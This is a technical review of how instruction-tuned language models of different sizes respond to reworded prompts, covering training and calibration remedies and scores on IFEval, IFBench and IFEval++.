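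Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether tuned models perform well on instructions with new wordings. They recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of smaller tasks. They compared these with instructions from the collections used to tune the models, applying both sets to the same benchmark tasks. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

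The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four groups of tasks, with the standard deviation across instructions in brackets.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Instructions seen in tuning | New instructions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 3 | 57.3 (1.7) | 54.2 (5.1) | 3.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | 7 | 44.1 (2.3) | 38.5 (4.7) | 5.6 |
| T0++ | 11 | 52.6 (2.3) | 49.8 (2.8) | 2.8 |
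| Flan-T5-11B | 11 | 61.4 (2.1) | 59.2 (5.2) | 2.2 |
| Alpaca-13B | 13 | 49.1 (2.3) | 43.9 (4.9) | 5.2 |

The table gives Alpaca-13B's standard deviation on new instructions as 4.9, the average of its four task groups, instead of the published 14.0. Sun and colleagues describe the average drop in accuracy as over five points, but the five drops in their results average 3.8. The standard deviation at least doubled on new instructions in four of the five models, so stability changed more than the drop in accuracy suggests.

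The drop also depended on the task. On classification with more than two categories, Alpaca-7B lost 15.7 points and Alpaca-13B lost 14.0. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2, perhaps because the students' instructions for MMLU resembled the familiar ones. Sun and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the instructions' hidden states in Flan-T5-11B. The new MMLU instructions were closer to their nearest familiar instruction than the BIG-bench ones were, but across all instructions the link between distance and accuracy loss was weak (p = 0.08).

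Novelty may not be the only cause, because the familiar instructions were general, such as a request to pick one category for a text, while the students wrote instructions for particular BIG-bench tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) objects that earlier comparisons of seen and unseen phrasings did not use the same input examples for both. That objection hardly applies to Sun and colleagues, who ran both sets of instructions on the same tasks.

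Another of their results suggests that familiarity with an instruction matters a great deal. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5-11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. The wrong instruction asked for the same form of output, such as a category, so the model may have used it mainly as a cue for the type of answer.

Across Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the performance gap between seen and new instructions did not seem to shrink as the models got larger. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the gap slightly.

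### Training on many phrasings

The simplest remedy is to tune the model on several templates instead of one:

1. Collect several templates for each training task. The training datasets used by Sadrieh and Štefánik had about six each on average.
2. Put every training example into every template, so that the same question and answer appear in several wordings.
3. Train on all the versions with the usual objective, which rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability.

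Training on all templates instead of one helped the small models most. The worst-template score rose by about 10 points for both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B and by 7 points for Qwen3-8B, but fell by 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the drop partly to Llama-3.1-8B's already high score after single-template tuning, which left less room for improvement. Using more templates also means more training steps, so they trained the two small models on one template for five passes through the data instead of one. The extra passes produced less than half of the gain in the worst-template score that training on all templates did.

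How the templates are grouped in training also matters. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template, which gives the direction each weight should move to reduce the error. For 57% of the trained weights in Llama-3.2-1B and 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, at least two templates had gradients in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels part of the update. Putting only one template in each batch avoids this, and it raised the worst-template score of Llama-3.2-1B to 36.3, compared with 31.0 when templates were shuffled together.

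Sadrieh also tried to resolve the conflict directly with a method called Prompt-TIES, which first discards the smallest fifth of the values in each template's gradient. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining gradients across templates and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. If three templates give one weight gradients of +4, +1 and −2, the sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES drops the −2 and gives +2.5, whereas plain averaging gives +1.

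This method and a variant that discards gradients at random roughly halved the variance of each question's score across templates on the 0.6B and 1B models, but gave no such advantage on the 8B models. Sadrieh suspects that the cause is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Both of his studies used LoRA on the 8B models but trained every weight in the smaller models.

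Greater consistency did not always mean better answers. Of six cause-and-effect questions chosen because the ordinary model's answers varied most, Prompt-TIES answered four the same way under every template, but got one of those four wrong.

Using many templates works better than choosing one good one. Sadrieh found that scores and stability generally improved with more templates, though with diminishing gains. The best single template for Qwen3-0.6B was also the best for Llama-3.2-1B on only about 30% of datasets.

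### Penalising different answers

Consistency training adds a penalty when a model treats equivalent prompts differently. For two phrasings of one question, the training loss is

L = CE₁ + CE₂ + λ × JS(p₁, p₂)

CE₁ and CE₂ are the usual losses for failing to give the correct answer under each phrasing, p₁ and p₂ are the model's output probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

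JS(p₁, p₂) = ½ Σ p₁ log(p₁/m) + ½ Σ p₂ log(p₂/m), where m = (p₁ + p₂)/2

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.5 under the other, m is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.10. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, even if both favour the wrong answer, so the loss still needs the CE terms.

Sun and colleagues used a related penalty on Flan-T5-3B and Alpaca-7B, which were already instruction-tuned. They had GPT-4 paraphrase about 1,000 instructions for each model, then penalised differences between the model's outputs for the original instruction and for its paraphrase. They froze each model and trained only a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the instruction.

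Accuracy on the new BIG-bench instructions rose from 51.9% to 53.7% for the 3B model and from 42.9% to 46.6% for the 7B model. The gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for the 3B model and from 4.7 to 1.3 points for the 7B model. Without the penalty, the soft prompt had almost no effect, and retraining all the weights on the paraphrases made both models worse. The method worked at both sizes, but the two models come from different families, so we can't tell from them whether size affects the gain.

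Sadrieh and Štefánik found that PPCL, whose loss appears above, mostly did no better than training on varied templates, and this seems to be because it generalised poorly. On new questions from the training tasks, the average divergence between Llama-3.2-1B's outputs under different templates was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.109 after single-template tuning. On unseen tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.070 after single-template tuning, so the model was less consistent with the penalty than without it.

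They also tested CoIN, which pulls together the hidden states of the same question in different templates and pushes apart those of different questions in similar templates. CoIN had the highest mean score on Qwen3-8B, 67.3, but on the other three models it matched or trailed simpler ways of mixing templates.

### Corrections at inference

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared training against methods that don't change the weights. They tested eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, using 10 formats per task of the kind FormatSpread generates. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

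Batch calibration did best. It estimates a model's preference for each label from a batch of unlabelled questions, then subtracts that preference. Suppose the average log probability over the batch is −0.4 for "positive" and −1.2 for "negative". If the model gives one review −0.6 and −0.8, it would answer "positive". Subtracting the averages leaves −0.2 and +0.4, so the answer becomes "negative". Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration makes a similar correction but estimates the preference from an input with no content.

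Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. But it assumes that the labels are roughly equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than that of any other method, because it corrected a label preference that was partly right.

Template ensembling asks a model the same question in several formats, five in this study, and averages the probabilities of each answer. This significantly reduced the spread in four models but took five times the computation. It also lowered accuracy, because one poor format could distort the average.

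Tuning with LoRA on varied formats raised accuracy far more than the other methods, but it significantly reduced the spread in only one model. It did not change the spread significantly in six others, and in one the spread grew. Adding a consistency penalty to the LoRA tuning gave lower accuracy and a wider spread than tuning on varied formats alone.

LoRA's accuracy gains also depended on tuning with examples from the same 52 tasks. Tuning on data from another collection lowered accuracy below the untuned baseline. Tuning can therefore raise the mean score without reducing the swing across prompts, and the higher mean may not carry over to new tasks.

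### Do larger tuned models swing less?

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared greedy decoding, where the written answer must match the correct one exactly, with probability ranking, which always gives a valid option. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average standard deviation across formats in brackets. These standard deviations are half the published error bars.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Probability ranking |
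|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48 (14.0) | 58 (3.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 (16.0) | 66 (1.5) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46 (5.5) | 46 (4.5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56 (6.5) | 57 (4.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 (5.5) | 63 (3.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49 (6.0) | 55 (4.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 59 (6.0) | 61 (4.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63 (7.0) | 67 (2.0) |

With probability ranking, the largest model in each family varied least. With greedy decoding, the largest Gemma and Qwen models varied slightly more than the smallest, and the largest and smallest Llama models varied equally. Larger tuned models may therefore be more consistent in which option they rank highest, but not in whether they write it in an acceptable form.

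Frontier models were much steadier than smaller models on a subset of 10 tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1, a closed model, and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active per token. It was 19.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Accuracy can't explain all of this difference, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-7B had similar scores, 62.4% and 60.5%. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness, but the models also differ in training. The frontier models' prompts also told them in capitals to output only the answer. If the small models' prompts lacked this instruction, it could account for some of the difference in spread between formats. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the spread further, to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

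### When a model should react to wording

Lower prompt sensitivity is not always better, because a base model can look stable by ignoring the instruction. Instruction tuning trains a model to base its output on the words of the request, so a model that follows instructions closely might react more when those words change. The POSIX results fit this argument, because all five tuned models were more sensitive than their base versions to paraphrases of open-ended requests.

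Whether the reaction is correct depends on whether the new wording asks for something different:

| Change to the prompt | What should change in the response |
|---|---|
| "Classify this review" becomes "Label this review" | Nothing |
| A colon after "Answer" becomes a dash | Nothing |
| "Which statement is true?" becomes "Which statement is false?" | The answer |
| "Explain photosynthesis" becomes "Briefly explain photosynthesis" | The length, but not the facts |
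| "Answer the question" becomes "Answer as a careless student would" | The answer may become wrong |

By this test, the drop in accuracy that Sun and colleagues found is fragility. A multiple-choice question has the same correct answer under any valid instruction, so following the instruction closely cannot justify a wrong answer. Flan-T5-11B's preference for a familiar but wrong instruction also suggests that it was not following the instructions closely.

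Models can also react too little to changes in a prompt. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant or misleading prompts often left performance unchanged, and larger models did worse when an instruction was negated. A measure based only on whether answers are identical would count some of this insensitivity as robustness. Consistency training could likewise teach a model to ignore real differences if its paraphrases are not equivalent, because it penalizes the model for answering them differently. Tests of tuned models should therefore include prompts that change the meaning as well as ones that change only the form.

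### The missing comparison

Several experiments vary how a model is tuned while keeping its size fixed. Sadrieh and Štefánik did so for each of their four models, and Chatterjee and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B tuned only on FLAN to Meta's chat version. None of these experiments includes a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

There is weaker evidence on how the same tuning recipe affects models of different sizes. The Flan-T5 models come closest to a same-recipe comparison because they share a tuning collection, but the largest has only 11 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues did not compare them with their untuned versions. Sadrieh and Štefánik used the same data for small and 8B models, but used LoRA only for the 8B ones. They also left the output layer of Qwen3-8B untrained, which Sadrieh thinks may explain some of that model's unusual results.

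Their comparison of model sizes also depends on the scoring method. After single-template tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a wider spread in Rouge-L than Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-0.6B had a slightly narrower one than Qwen3-8B. Both results reversed under probability ranking, where the spread was 14.2 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 19.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 10.3 for Qwen3-0.6B and 7.3 for Qwen3-8B.

There seems to be no published experiment that applies the same instruction-tuning recipe to a family of base models from about 1 to 70 billion parameters and measures prompt sensitivity before and after. Such an experiment would need the same examples, templates and number of training steps at every size, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA throughout. It would test each model on phrasings seen in training and on new ones, scoring both its generated answers and its ranking of answer options by probability.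 It would compare sizes only on questions that all the models can answer under at least one prompt. Repeating the experiment with preference training added would show whether that stage accounts for the greater sensitivity to paraphrases in chat models.

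## How far do small models trail on IFEval and its successors?

On IFEval, the best current models with about 4 billion parameters score 6 to 7 points below models from the same family that are seven or eight times larger, while models with 2 billion or fewer trail by 10 to 32 points. On IFBench, a 2025 test with less familiar types of constraint, the same 4-billion-parameter models trail by about 16 points. The gap is smaller on IFEval partly because the test has become too easy to separate good models. Developers also train on its constraint types, which may also narrow the gap.

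### How IFEval works

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval's 541 prompts in four steps:

1. They took a base request, such as "write an essay", and added one to three constraints chosen at random from the 25 types.
2. They used a language model to find illogical prompts, such as one asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words, and removed them.
3. They had a language model rephrase each remaining prompt, so that the same constraint appears in several wordings.
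4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

According to *M-IFEval* (2025), a multilingual version of IFEval, 305 of the prompts (56.4%) have one constraint, 179 (33.1%) have two and 57 (10.5%) have three, for a total of 834 constraints. Forty-nine prompts forbid certain words, but only ten ask the model to choose from a list of answers, so one failure among those ten moves the score for that type of constraint by 10 percentage points.

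One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. A program checks only the word count, so the one-word response "Napoleon" would pass. Dong and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a response must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt, but they would like future tests to judge the content too.

### Four scores from the same responses

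IFEval's instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints met, and its prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose constraints are all met. Each has a strict and a loose form. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks seven versions made by removing the asterisks used for bold type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and counts a constraint as met if the original or any of them passes.

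Under loose scoring, a model that opens with "Sure, here it is:" before a correct answer still passes. The table shows a constructed test of four prompts and seven constraints.

| Constraints in the prompt | Response | Met, strict | Met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | Contains no commas | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| End with the exact phrase "Order today." | Ends with the phrase in bold, so asterisks surround it | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
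| Lower case only; include "steel" | Opens with "Sure, here it is:" on its own line, then meets both | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| A title in double angle brackets; exactly four bullet points; at most 50 words | Has the title and 45 words, but six bullet points | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The strict scores are 25% by prompt (one of four) and 57% by constraint (four of seven). The loose scores are 75% and 86%. Loose scoring can also pass real failures. If the last response had five bullet points, with the fifth on its last line, deleting that line would leave four, and the response would pass.

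Papers differ in which of these scores they report. Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy, as do the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Other papers average all four scores, among them *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models built for devices, and *GEM* (2026). *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calls the average the "standard evaluation protocol".

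Averaging IFEval's four accuracy scores usually gives a higher figure than prompt-level strict accuracy alone, and the increase is larger for weaker models. In Zhou and colleagues' original results, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on prompt-level strict accuracy and averaged 81.3% across the four scores, while PaLM 2 Small scored 43.1% and averaged 51.2%. Averaging therefore cuts the gap between the two models from 33.8 points to 30.1, and it would probably favor small models in the same way.

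Mixing the two kinds of score can produce false trends. *GEM* reports an average of 86.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while another study reports a prompt-level strict score of 81.2% for its successor, Qwen3.5-4B. The newer model's lower score may only reflect the different scoring method, since averaging raised GPT-4's score by about as much.

Counting constraints instead of prompts can change a ranking. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by different methods on the same examples. One passed 379 prompts and 644 constraints, and another passed 375 prompts and 646 constraints.

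### IFEval scores by size

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers translation requests with constraints, such as keeping to a glossary, but it also reports IFEval scores for 15 models. All were run under one set-up, so their scores are easier to compare than figures collected from each developer. Scoring was prompt-level strict, and the open models ran with reasoning switched off.

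The table covers the three families with several sizes. For mixture-of-experts models, active parameters are in brackets. Google designed Gemma 4's E2B and E4B for phones and similar devices, and the effective sizes in their names leave out some embedding weights. The last column is each model's failure rate divided by that of the best model in its family.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | IFEval score (%) | Gap to family's best (points) | Failures relative to family's best |
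|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 55.1 | 31.8 | 3.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 67.1 | 19.8 | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 81.2 | 5.7 | 1.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 84.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 (3) | 86.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 86.9 | Best | Best |
| Gemma 4 E2B | About 2 | 80.4 | 12.7 | 2.9 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 4 | 85.8 | 7.4 | 2.1 times |
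| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 (4) | 89.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 93.2 | Best | Best |
| Hy-MT2-1.8B | 1.8 | 80.2 | 9.6 | 1.9 times |
| Hy-MT2-7B | 7 | 86.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 times |
| Hy-MT2-30B-A3B | 30 (3) | 89.8 | Best | Best |

Each doubling in size adds about 11 points for Qwen3.5 models up to about 4 billion parameters, but only about 2 points beyond that. Gemma 4 gains 5 points from E2B to E4B and then about 2.5 per doubling up to 31B. With 541 prompts, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences among the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more could be due to chance.

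Some small models nearly match much larger ones from other families. Gemma 4 E4B and Hy-MT2-7B each score about a point below Qwen3.5-27B. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that E2B, with a tenth of the parameters, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B across a set of standard benchmarks. On IFEval, E2B scores 80.4%, a little below the 84.3% that Dong and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 27B, while E4B scores slightly above it. The comparison is approximate because Dong and colleagues corrected some of the prompts before testing.

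Small models have also caught up with older large ones. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B both score higher than GPT-4 did in 2023 (76.9%). In Dong and colleagues' test, Qwen3-0.6B scored 58.0%, close to GPT-3.5-turbo-1106's 61.6%. In early 2024, InternLM2-7B ranked second among models of its size in its developers' comparison, with an average of 48.5%. Its prompt-level strict score was probably lower.

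Training can matter as much as size. Hy-MT2-1.8B scores 13 points above Qwen3.5-2B, despite being slightly smaller and trained for translation. Sun, Zheng and colleagues work at Tencent, which also makes Hy-MT2, so an independent test would be useful. For mixture-of-experts models, the number of active parameters alone is also a poor guide to performance. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about as many active parameters as E4B, but its score is roughly midway between those of E4B and the 31B model.

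None of the open models in the table reaches 70 billion parameters. The closest comparison comes from Dong and colleagues, who tested 26 open models and found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored highest, at 92.1%. Gemma 4 31B does about as well with less than half the parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the Llama model's lead, because its predecessor of the same size, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, placed no higher than seventh.

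### Why a ceiling hides the gap

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scored 96.3% in Sun, Zheng and colleagues' test, failing only 20 of the 541 prompts. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in Dong and colleagues' test. Sixteen of the 26 open models they tested scored between 82.4% and 88.4%, so IFEval can barely rank them. Some of the remaining failures may come from the benchmark itself, since Dong and colleagues found flawed or ambiguous prompts in the original set.

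Easy prompts shrink the gap in overall scores because small and large models both pass them. For example, if both models pass the easiest 80% of a test's prompts, and the small model passes a quarter of the rest while the large one passes three quarters, their scores would be 85% and 95%. The overall gap would be 10 points, compared with 50 points on the hard prompts.

Gemma 4 E4B trails the 31B model by only 7.4 points, but it fails twice as many prompts. For someone whose software breaks whenever a response misses a constraint, the larger model would halve the breakages, at least on prompts like these.

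### IFBench and its 58 new constraint types

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that IFEval had saturated and that most models had overfitted to its 25 constraint types. They built IFBench with 58 new verifiable constraint types. Some came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to test particular skills. Examples include using two statements for every question, writing every few words in French, and using every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang.

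The test adds these constraints to 300 real user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its request. A separate set of 29 constraint types, IFTrain, lets models train on verifiable constraints without seeing the types used in the test.

IFBench prompts have at most two constraints and IFEval prompts at most three, so the number of constraints does not explain why models score lower on IFBench. The table gives Sun, Zheng and colleagues' prompt-level strict scores for the same models on both tests, and each model's gap to the best in its family on each test.

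| Model | IFBench score (%) | Gap on IFBench (points) | Gap on IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 19.7 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25.3 | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.3 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.0 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3 | Best | Best |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.0 | 22.7 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.0 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 45.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
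| Gemma 4 31B | 48.7 | Best | Best |
| Hy-MT2-1.8B | 35.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Hy-MT2-7B | 35.3 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| Hy-MT2-30B-A3B | 50.7 | Best | Best |

IFEval separates the smallest models better than IFBench does, but IFBench is better at separating larger ones. From 0.8B to 4B parameters, the Qwen3.5 score rises by 26 points on IFEval and by less than 8 on IFBench, where the 2B and 4B models differ by six prompts. From 4B to 27B, the score rises by 16 points on IFBench and by less than 6 on IFEval. A developer who looked only at IFEval might therefore underestimate the benefit of using a model larger than 4B.

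Comparing odds, the number of prompts a model passes for each one it fails, helps show how much of this comes from the ceiling. On IFEval, Gemma 4 E4B passes 6.0 prompts per failure and the 31B model passes 13.6, a ratio of 2.3. On IFBench, the odds are 0.47 and 0.95, a ratio of 2.0. The gap between the two Gemma models is about the same on both tests in odds, although it is more than twice as wide on IFBench in points.

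The gap between the Qwen3.5 models is larger on IFBench than on IFEval even when measured in odds. The 27B model's odds of success are 1.5 times the 4B model's on IFEval and 2.0 times on IFBench. Training on IFEval's constraint types may account for some of the 4B model's score on that test, but IFBench has only 300 prompts, so the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance.

Closed models have moved well ahead on IFBench. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In Sun, Zheng and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.3%, more than 20 points above the best open model, while its lead on IFEval was 3 points. However, Gemini's size is unpublished, and the open models may have scored lower because they were run without reasoning.

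Small models from 2024 show the same contrast between the two tests. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.2% on IFEval and 27.0% on IFBench for Qwen2.5-7B. Pyatkin and colleagues report 74.7% and 31.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the same model, so the set-up alone can move either score by about 4 points. Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, scored 82.4% on IFEval, about 8 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but 28.9% on IFBench, about 2 points below it.

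The failures are concentrated in particular skills. An earlier version of Tülu 3 8B met 94% of IFEval's format constraints, such as adding a title, and 69% of its length constraints. On IFBench, it met 45% of the counting constraints, 13% of the sentence constraints and 7% of the word constraints.

### What a high IFEval score shows

Developers often train models on the constraint types that IFEval tests. Pyatkin and colleagues say the most common way to improve instruction following is to generate synthetic training data. They cite the report on Nemotron-4 340B, a model whose developers combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A model trained this way may have had thousands of examples of avoiding commas before it is tested on that constraint.

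Removing the test's prompts from the training data doesn't solve this problem. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* describes filtering its training examples for overlap with IFEval's prompts. This keeps a model from memorising those prompts, but a new request with a familiar constraint would still pass the filter.

Even matching the test's range of numbers in training seems to raise IFEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's constraint types, but with numbers outside the test's range. For example, training prompts might cap responses at 20 to 40 sentences where the test caps them at 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range.

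The low scores on IFBench are weaker evidence of overfitting than Pyatkin and colleagues suggest. They chose challenging constraints, so IFBench is harder than IFEval as well as less familiar, even though the task and scoring are the same. A model that had never seen either test would probably fail a constraint such as writing every few words in French. New constraint types as simple as "use no commas" would separate overfitting from difficulty, because a model that had overfitted would do worse on them than on IFEval's.

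IFBench may also stop being new to models. Its constraint list and checking programs are public, and Goldstein and colleagues already treat it as familiar to a model trained on IFTrain. That training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.0% to 43.0%.

IFEval still predicts other kinds of constraint following when the models differ greatly in ability. Across the 15 models that Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested, the models' IFEval ranking correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on the researchers' translation benchmark. The researchers attribute much of this to size, since the smallest models come last on every test. Among the eight best translation models, the correlation fell to 0.65, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

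*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that go against their training habits, such as giving advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, or deliberately answering a question wrongly. It has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and language models judge the responses. The table gives scores in percent on the English half for two sizes of Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models.

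| Model | Parameters (billions) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 (3) | 30.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 (22) | 40.3 | 54.2 |

The larger model does better in both columns, but reasoning makes a bigger difference than size. The 30B model with reasoning beats the 235B model without it by 9 points. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 50.3%, while o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, scored 75.7%.

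Giving a model a role in the prompt can also greatly reduce its compliance with constraints. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist. They added IFEval-type constraints to each task, ran it with and without the role, and scored the responses with IFEval's own checks. The strict score of all eight models was 17 to 30 points lower with the role.

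Larger models' scores also dropped. The drop was 24.5 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 27.0 for the 9B model and 28.9 for the largest, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in Dong and colleagues' IFEval test, had the biggest drop, 30.1 points. These figures suggest that a score on plain prompts overstates how often a model of any size will meet the same constraints in a role-play conversation. They don't show that large models are more easily distracted by a role, because a model with a higher score has more points to lose.

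## Does a model that follows an instruction once follow it when reworded?

Both large and small models often fail to follow a reworded version of an instruction they followed before. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct met every constraint on 92.1% of IFEval's prompts, but it did so under all ten versions of a prompt only 71.0% of the time. Small models lost a larger share of their scores, partly because they were less accurate to begin with. When a small model fails a reworded request, it often gives the right answer in the wrong format.

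### Ten versions of one prompt

For IFEval++, Dong and colleagues added nine new versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind in the table. The original prompt in this example asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

| Kind of version | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same request in other words | At least 400 words |
| Added distractor | The same request, plus a rule about blank lines between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
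| Changed constraint or task | The same blog post, but with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

Some constraints, such as a request for JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data), have no number to change. For these, the third kind of version changes the task and keeps the constraint.

A language model wrote the new versions of the prompts, and GPT-5-mini checked each one against the code that would score the responses. When Dong and colleagues tested this check on 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts, it caught 2,997. Impossible requests therefore probably caused few of the failures.

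Only the rephrasings are prompt variants in the strict sense, because the other two kinds ask for something slightly different. "Around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400". But in a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues found that even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many of Qwen3-8B's responses fail. They gave the model 48 requests with a word limit and moved the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-32B was unstable in the same way.

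### Counting only complete successes

The measure, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a prompt only if it passes all k versions:

reliable@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 if the model passes all k versions of prompt i, otherwise 0]

N is the number of original prompts, here 541. With k = 1, the measure equals ordinary IFEval accuracy. The full benchmark uses k = 10.

Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 requests under each of ten wordings. If the same ten requests fail every time, reliable@10, the share of requests passed under all ten wordings, is 90%. If failures are independent across wordings, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the model fails a different ten requests under each wording, it is zero. Accuracy under each wording is 90% in all three cases, so testing only one wording cannot distinguish them.

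Real models fall between the first two cases. The table compares each model's reliable@10 with the score it would get if its failures were independent, calculated from its IFEval accuracy. It also shows the share of original prompts that each model passed ten times out of ten when Dong and colleagues sampled its responses at temperature 1. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original prompt | Ten independent tries (calculated) | Same prompt ten times | Ten versions |
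|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 4 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 20 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 27 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 44 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Every model does much better than it would if its failures were independent, so failures cluster on particular requests. Every model also scores 12 to 18 points lower on ten versions than on ten repeats of one prompt, so chance alone does not explain the fall. Qwen3-8B and the 70B Llama each keep 83% of their score on repeats. Much of the larger model's lead over Qwen3-8B is therefore already there when the wording stays the same. The comparison is rough because Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding for the ten versions and sampling for the repeats.

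### Does the fall depend on size?

Dong and colleagues tested 20 closed and 26 open models. The table gives percentage scores for five of the open models and GPT-5, which did best overall. The fourth column shows the effect of wording alone, because it counts only the original prompt and its three rephrasings.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions | Share of original score lost over all ten |
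|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 58.0 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 85.2 | 74.5 | 52.5 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 87.6 | 79.5 | 58.8 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 84.3 | 77.8 | 61.6 | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 71.0 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Unpublished | 95.9 | 90.4 | 78.4 | 18% |

The share lost shrinks as models get larger. Rephrasings caused the smallest losses for most models. The 70B Llama lost only about 3 points to them, while Qwen3-0.6B lost nearly 17. But a less accurate model is also more likely to fail at least one of ten versions.

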